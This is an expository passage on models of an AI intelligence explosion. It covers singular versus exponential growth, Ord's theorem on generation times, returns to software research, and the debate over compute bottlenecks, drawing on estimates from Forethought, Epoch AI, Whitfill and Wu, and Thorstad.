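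At A = 1 the logarithm is zero and growth never starts, so Moravec used A(1 + log A). With k at 0.693 a year as before, this curve reaches a thousand in three years and 3.3 million in four. The p = 1.2 curve takes 5.4 years to reach a thousand, and it overtakes Moravec's curve only in the last thousandth of a second before becoming infinite. Whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time is therefore almost no guide to how fast it rises over the range that matters to people.

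In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a test for whether growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. The test covers every equation in which the speed of improvement depends only on A. It divides the growth of A into tiny steps and adds up the time each step takes at the speed for that level of A, all the way to infinity. If the total is finite, growth is singular. When the speed is A log A or A log A log(log A), growth just fails to be singular, but raising the last factor in either expression to any power above 1 makes it singular.

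Kurzweil preferred A log A to any p above 1, because he thought it hard to explain how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. He argued that the value of a network to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, which makes its total value proportional to n log n. Ord gives a similar example for AI. If each AI researcher benefits slightly from the work of all the others, total progress could be proportional to the number of researchers times its logarithm. He admits that this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of smooth equations, and that a little duplicated effort or a growing scarcity of ideas could push growth out of that range.

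### Improvement in rounds

Ord's main point is that smooth equations leave out the delay between finding an improvement and benefiting from it. In dA/dt = kA^p, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, an AI that finds a better training method doesn't benefit from it until someone trains a new model. Improvement therefore comes in rounds, and Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. It might be decades for a new kind of chip-making machine, months for a better way to train models, and seconds for a change to the software around a model.

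He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, A passes any given level after a finite number of rounds, and those rounds are over before the total time runs out.

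Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and add only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on to A. Only the second process reaches infinity. Yet if both start at A = 1, after about two units of time A has more than 600 digits in the first process and is about 3 in the second. The theorem can be used to tell whether a process is singular, but not whether it is dangerous.

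Ord applies the theorem to the simplified version of Solomonoff's argument that Chalmers also uses, with doublings of computing speed that take two years, one year, six months and so on. Both conditions hold, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds are unaffected, and every later round takes three months:

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
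|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |
| 10 | – | about 540 million |

With the minimum time per round, speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year, instead of becoming infinite in a finite time. That is still faster than the roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate for today, and it assumes that each round only doubles the speed. If each round instead added the square of the current level, A would go from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million in five rounds, or 15 months. A fixed minimum of any length rules out singular growth but still allows very fast growth.

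Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same conclusion with a smooth equation in which AI starts to help research only after a fixed delay. With a three-month delay and p at about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold after 6.4 months and a trillionfold after another 6.4. They warn that their proof does not cover systems with a second feedback loop that acts instantly. Ord also considers very short loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself within seconds, but he thinks the gains would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same. That is a reasonable guess about engineering, but the theorem does not establish it. In practice, the minimum length of a round depends on how long training, experiments and testing take.

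Rounds also make the timing harder to predict. In a separate model without delays, Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random moments, more often as A rises. In the smooth version of this model, A reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If each improvement adds 1%, this happens between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each one doubles A, the range widens to 9.7–31.9 months. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. But if progress depends on a few large breakthroughs, even someone who knew the growth equation exactly could not say when the explosion would come.

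A related mistake is to confuse generation time with doubling time. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year and 81-million-fold in two. The doubling time would keep falling, yet A would never reach infinity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, because whether growth is singular depends on everything that happens afterwards. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

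### Why the curve should flatten

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Some economists reject any equation that produces one. Sandberg describes two who considered a model of knowledge plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never starts from zero at a finite date. Among equations with a fixed exponent p, only p = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a simple model need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, but physicists use them successfully wherever those infinities don't arise.

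Real growth of this kind usually ends in an S-curve. The simplest version multiplies the exponential equation by a factor that shrinks as A approaches a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is small, the factor is almost 1 and the ceiling has no visible effect. Growth is fastest when A reaches half the ceiling, and then the curve levels off. Suppose the ceiling is a million and the other numbers are as before. After 15 years the S-curve is at about 31,700 and the pure exponential at 32,800, a gap that a rough measurement could easily miss. After 25 years the S-curve has almost stopped growing, at 971,000, while the exponential has passed 33 million.

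The same correction works for p = 1.2. That curve still rises a thousandfold in 5.4 years and reaches half a million in about 6.8 years, when the ceiling is slowing it sharply. With p = 1, reaching half a million under the same ceiling takes 20 years. A ceiling far above the starting point therefore prevents the infinity but still allows most of the explosion. The important unknown is the ceiling's height. Ord lists several possible ceilings, some of them much lower than the limits of intelligence itself. For example, neural networks may be a poor design compared with the best possible one, or the available data may lack information that an AI needs to learn certain skills. An explosion that stalled at one of these lower ceilings would leave an AI far short of the all-knowing machine that some discussions assume.

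Ord thinks a trajectory with four phases is quite plausible. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, rounds become shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and capability then levels off as it nears its ceiling. Hyperbolic equations could describe the second phase well, even though they fail in the third. Society could also be in trouble without any change in the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times faster, Ord points out, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

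### What A measures

All these equations treat A as a number, but it is unclear what the number should measure. Many recent models use computational efficiency, which has clear units. But higher efficiency provides more AI labour, not necessarily better thinking, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

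Measuring intelligence directly is harder. Researchers don't agree on what it is, and even if they could rank every AI system, the ranking wouldn't show how much better one system was than another. The 2018 post from Princeton CITP inadvertently illustrates this with computer chess. Over more than thirty years, the Elo ratings of chess programs rose nearly linearly, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The post suggests that designing machines might be like playing chess, in which case machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

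But an Elo rating is logarithmic, as Ord observes. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the straight line doesn't establish that returns are diminishing. Returns might still be diminishing in AI research, but finding out would require measuring how much a better AI speeds up the design of the next one, and chess ratings contain little evidence about that.

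Switching between a scale and its logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove an infinity, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Some other changes of scale can remove an infinity. For example, if a machine fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, and finally never, its average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while its success rate goes from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Ord compares this to an early mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

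He has the same concern about the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of computer tasks METR tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. It could still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

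## The software loop: AI that improves AI

Better AI software lets the same chips do more AI research, and that research can produce still better software. Nobody has to build a factory or wait for new chips, so this could be the fastest part of the improvement loop. If progress kept speeding up this way on a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*. Whether progress would speed up depends on how much research labour each improvement adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

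### One turn of the loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine a single AI that can do everything a human AI researcher does and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month.

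What happens next depends on how many papers the second doubling takes. The table continues their example for two cases.

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the work needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In the second, the work grows by half while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If the work exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

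A real loop would start with far more than one AI. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first AI able to do all of a researcher's work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. In that case, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts until better software reduced the computation needed.

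### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress, and several recent papers apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, measured so that doubling it doubles the research labour the same chips can supply. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the pace.

The exponent λ measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is probably below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%.

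The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size could improve software by the same percentage every year indefinitely. At β = 0.5, the team's percentage rate of improvement falls by 29% each time software doubles.

As long as people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it, L depends on the software itself. With a fixed amount of compute C, research labour is L = CA, and the equation becomes:

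dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when the growth exponent p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r is the *returns to software research*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Eleventh doubling, compared with the first |
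|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 7% less time | half the time |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 11% more time | 2.8 times as long |

Ord's theorem about singular growth uses similar equations, but Ord writes r for the exponent called p here. The usual r and Ord's r cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. In the first row of the table, the usual r is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

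Compute appears only in k, so in this model buying more chips speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. A company with a huge budget could improve its AI very quickly without being in a self-amplifying loop. A company could also enter such a loop without anybody noticing, because acceleration is slow just above the threshold. Burtsev also finds that amplification can end when the remaining ideas become too hard to find.

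The idea of a threshold is older than these equations. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gets by using its existing ability to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led on average to k new ones. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. Had the reaction not relied on them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Past the threshold, the speed therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

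The analogy is imperfect because a k above 1 gives exponential growth, while an r above 1 gives growth faster than exponential. Yudkowsky expected high returns, partly because evolution didn't need exponentially more time to produce each step from earlier hominids to modern humans. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. Both points make high returns more plausible, but neither measures how hard AI software is to improve. Yudkowsky treated that as an open problem and asked for explicit return curves to compare with history.

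### Estimating r

The ratio r can be estimated while people still do the research. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, growth in the number of researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of research labour equals β times the growth rate of software. This makes r the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. If software doubles three times while the number of researchers doubles twice, r is 1.5.

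Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind for several fields. Most come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimising plans) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical yes-or-no constraints | 3.5 |
| Computer algorithms in general | about 4 |

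Of the six figures, only the one for chess is below 1, though the range for image recognition, 0.8 to 2.4, also extends below it. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement rate of 28% a year by 7%, the approximate growth rate of American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

They then adjusted for gains missing from the data. Better ways of using a finished model multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less compute, might raise it by another factor of two. Their overall guess for r was 1 to 4. But compute for experiments grew throughout the period they studied, which may explain some of the progress. To allow for fixed compute, they lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

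That final range includes both a loop that fades and one that accelerates strongly. It also depends heavily on judgement, because Eth and Davidson measured neither the upward adjustments nor the downward one. The underlying data are weak too. For language models, they cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If the number of researchers doubled every year, r would be 1.5 with a halving time of 8 months, 2.4 with 5 months and 0.86 with 14 months, so uncertainty about this rate alone is enough to change whether the loop would accelerate or fade.

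Counting researchers is no easier. The number of people in a field may grow while their average skill falls, and only some of them work on the most advanced systems. Most estimates also measure how efficiently models are trained, but the basic loop depends on how efficiently they run, which determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. Training and running efficiency may improve at similar rates, but nobody has shown that they must.

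Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for language models at 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2. But their article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing data are too poor, and the models used for such estimates too likely to be wrong, to settle the matter. They recommend targeted experiments on AI research.

One such problem is the assumption that λ stays constant however many researchers there are. At λ = 0.6, a hundred thousand times as many researchers would always make progress a thousand times faster. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He argues, for example, that no number of today's engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps must wait for the results of others. He proposes that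 research also needs "parallelization technology", such as better ways of dividing work among AI agents and combining their results.

If this technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual condition on r holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the software itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly than the software, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed chips, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but nobody has measured how large it would be.

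### How much progress in a year

Even a reliable value of r would not show how much change to expect. Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). Their simulations begin when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed and assume that people never pause the work to check its safety or legality.

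Three uncertain numbers drive the results:

- **The initial speed-up.** When the AI researchers start work, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster than it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to software research.** The value of r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so progress continues to accelerate after the initial jump in about 60% of simulations.
- **The ceiling.** Software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. As it gets closer, r falls towards zero.

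The initial speed-up is far below 900 because of crowding and because experiments still need compute. One source for the estimate of this speed-up was a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied that software progress would be about ten times faster. The ceiling is even more uncertain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI training could become about ten thousand times more efficient before it matched human learning, and they acknowledge that their estimate of further gains involves a fair amount of guesswork.

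They express the results in years of recent AI progress, and assume that better software and more compute each contributed half of that progress. With compute fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. The last column below is a separate calculation that uses the same range of initial speed-ups but assumes that the pace never changes afterwards.

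| Outcome | Davidson and Houlden's simulations | Initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | about 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | about 20% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | about 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

The two columns show nearly the same probabilities for progress within a year, so those headline figures depend mainly on the assumed initial speed-up. Continued feedback matters more over shorter periods. It doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months and accounts for the entire chance of ten years of progress in that time. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 but accepts the initial speed-up could therefore still expect very fast progress within a year.

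Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their exact numbers. Their model leaves out growth in compute, which would add to progress, and radically new approaches to AI. It also leaves out the possibility that current methods stop working soon after the loop begins. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change of method.

### Partial automation and connected loops

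The equations so far assume an AI that can do the whole research job. They also treat research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

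Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. In this model, AI never has to take over every task, as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough.

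For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses growth in the time horizon. Given how human completion times vary across METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the share of progress due to more compute, Tadepalli gets an r of 3.45.

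Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations covering the uncertainty in the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more useful finding is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. The capability result is harder to rely on, because it assumes that 96 test tasks represent the work of an AI laboratory. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

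Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They divide it into three steps, from research effort to algorithmic efficiency, from efficiency to AI capability, and from capability back to research effort. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even if staff and compute stop growing.

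Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Their figures imply that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. To keep the loop going, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. The actual gain since early 2025 was at most about 9% per point, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that probably overstated it. At 9%, seven points would not quite double research productivity. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

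That conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. They assume it triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold when every kind of software improvement is counted. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculate. This growth rate also dominates Tadepalli's results, and companies could greatly narrow the uncertainty by publishing what they know about it.

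Cunningham and colleagues also show how progress could accelerate, but only briefly. Suppose training a model depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one. Progress speeds up at first, but once the improved algorithm needs almost no compute, the other accounts for nearly all the compute that training still requires. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. AI might also get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including optimising its own code, without improving as much at other work. The software loop could then accelerate without much effect on the wider economy.

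Links between different kinds of research have the opposite effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) models a network in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Suppose a 1% gain in software or hardware leads to a further 0.8% gain in the same field and 0.3% in the other. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, but if both gain 1%, both then gain 1.1%, and the gains grow with every round. In a simple simulation in the paper, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere led to singular growth within six years.

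A less technical companion piece, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives 65% to a loop in which AI improves chip designs and 80% to one in which AI helps to manufacture more chips. The last two loops are slower because they involve factories. If r for the software loop is slightly below 1, progress might therefore surge at first, slow down, and speed up again when enough new chips arrive.

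### Do diminishing returns refute the loop?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for any such explosion is much weaker than its supporters believe. He considers it an extraordinary claim, needing extraordinary evidence, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow, including bottlenecks and physical limits. The reason most relevant to software is that good ideas become harder to find.

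Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and the rest take longer to catch. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In computing, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research at the end of the period as at the start. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

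The evidence for diminishing returns is strong, and the software equation already includes them as β. Thorstad's chip example shows that r can be high even when β is well above zero. Research effort grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so r was about 5. Davidson's estimates for computing hardware, which Eth and Davidson cite, are between 5 and 7, though they may be too high. Chip progress still didn't explode, because people did the research and their number grew only as fast as companies could hire them. Diminishing returns therefore make the loop harder to sustain but don't rule it out.

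Thorstad's stronger version of the argument is that diminishing returns compound over many rounds of improvement. If β is constant, this doesn't change r, because the growth in AI labour compounds too. But β may not be constant. If ideas become harder to find at an increasing rate, r falls, and an explosion that started with r above 1 would end once r dropped below 1. Eth and Davidson agree that this must happen eventually, because no fixed set of chips can support unlimited intelligence.

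So the disagreement is about how far AI would get before reaching a limit. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit lies just above human level. They argue that humans are probably the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. They also expect that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take far more computation than a human brain uses while a person grows up, which would leave plenty of room for better software. Thorstad accepts that research could carry AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but not many orders of magnitude beyond it.

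Chalmers claimed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that we can't infer a lasting pattern from one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The estimates of r use far more data, but they share this weakness because they all come from research by humans on systems that mostly fell short of human ability.

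Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. As with chess ratings, a straight line on one of these scales may hide faster growth in what matters. The software loop could also run on what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter. But Thorstad's point does mean that an r above 1 need not produce the vastly superior minds he doubts. A company could instead end up with a billion tireless researchers of roughly human ability, which would still transform science.

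## Limits inside research: computing power, time, data and evaluation

Even a billion tireless researchers would have to test their ideas. In AI research, that usually means training one model with a new idea and another without it, then comparing them, which takes chips and time. The researchers would also need training data and a way to tell which model is better. The usual equation for the software loop omits these needs because its only input is research labour.

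### Compute for experiments

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. With research compute K and research labour L, research output F is:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on output. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ), and output has no ceiling.

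Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1. Compute stays fixed while AI multiplies labour by 1,000. At σ = 2, each input is raised to the power ½, so output is (½ + ½√1,000)², or about 266.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

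Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the software equation to work out when progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies: r, the returns to software research, must exceed 1. If σ equals 1, only labour's share of the work grows, so r must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could already set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

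Even the middle case, σ = 1, sets a demanding condition for an intelligence explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use spending at AI companies to estimate that compute has a weight of about two-thirds in AI research. That weight cuts the effective value of r by about two-thirds, so their central estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

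A σ below 1 would still allow a large temporary speed-up. At 0.83, for example, research could approach 32 times its original pace before slowing as new ideas became harder to find.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what AI companies bought. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will increase its chips per employee much more than a company that can't. Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024.

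The first model counts raw research compute and gives σ = 2.58, which means labour can replace compute very well. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the models. This second model gives σ = −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

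The results differ because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as buyers do when a cheap input can replace an expensive one. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on those experiments, which is how buyers respond when they can't easily replace something.

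The data are too weak to decide between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, one dollar spent on research compute for every three spent on training, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so, as they acknowledge, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. The method also assumes that companies bought the cheapest mix of inputs for research, though some may have bought chips early to avoid a shortage.

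The first model relies on somewhat better data, but taking the size of the largest training runs into account completely changed the estimate of σ. That shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

More efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck in the second model. A method that halves the compute needed for an experiment also lets the company train a leading model that is effectively twice as large, so the experiment has to grow to match. Better extrapolation from small runs could help. If researchers could reliably predict full-size results from runs a thousandth of the size, they could do a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. A one-time gain like this wouldn't change the condition for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating could. Much of the dispute is therefore about how small an experiment can be and still be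 informative.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, answers an earlier form of the objection. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, those values would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times its present speed, no matter how many AI researchers a company had. Critics of the idea of an explosion had cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a cap of five or six times the present speed.

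Forethought gives several reasons for not applying these figures to AI research. The figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that raising every researcher from the median employee's level to the best employee's would speed up progress about sixfold.

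Forethought also considers what an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every piece of software and start from much better ideas. Forethought finds it implausible that progress would speed up less than tenfold, and doubts that it would speed up less than thirtyfold. That puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. Nobody has measured either the maximum speed or σ, though the maximum speed is easier to think about.

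On this view, compute wouldn't limit progress much until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests it would do so sooner. With a thousand times the labour, output rises 32-fold at σ = 1 but only 10-fold at σ = 0.83. Both increases are large, but the smaller one could make an intelligence explosion take months or years longer.

Forethought also anticipated the point about near-frontier experiments. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments close to their size. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second model, provided the progress came from new ideas.

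### Innovations that need scale

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that a large part of measured software progress in AI came from using a few old innovations at ever-larger scale. It cites experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large.

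When extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the total efficiency gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. A company that had adopted both could have seen its measured efficiency rise for years just by training bigger models. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would run out.

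This weakens Forethought's argument based on the past decade, since progress could have continued without many new discoveries. It also means estimates of r are too high, because they count gains from compute as gains from research. In a later article on data, Forethought concedes that if algorithmic progress would have been half as fast without growth in training compute, r should be half as large, which could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. The median r of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's simulations would then fall to 0.6.

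Another correction would raise r. Many estimates of r assume that software efficiency triples each year, but the Epoch AI essay's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Tenfold growth means about twice as many doublings as threefold growth, so it would roughly double r and could cancel the first correction.

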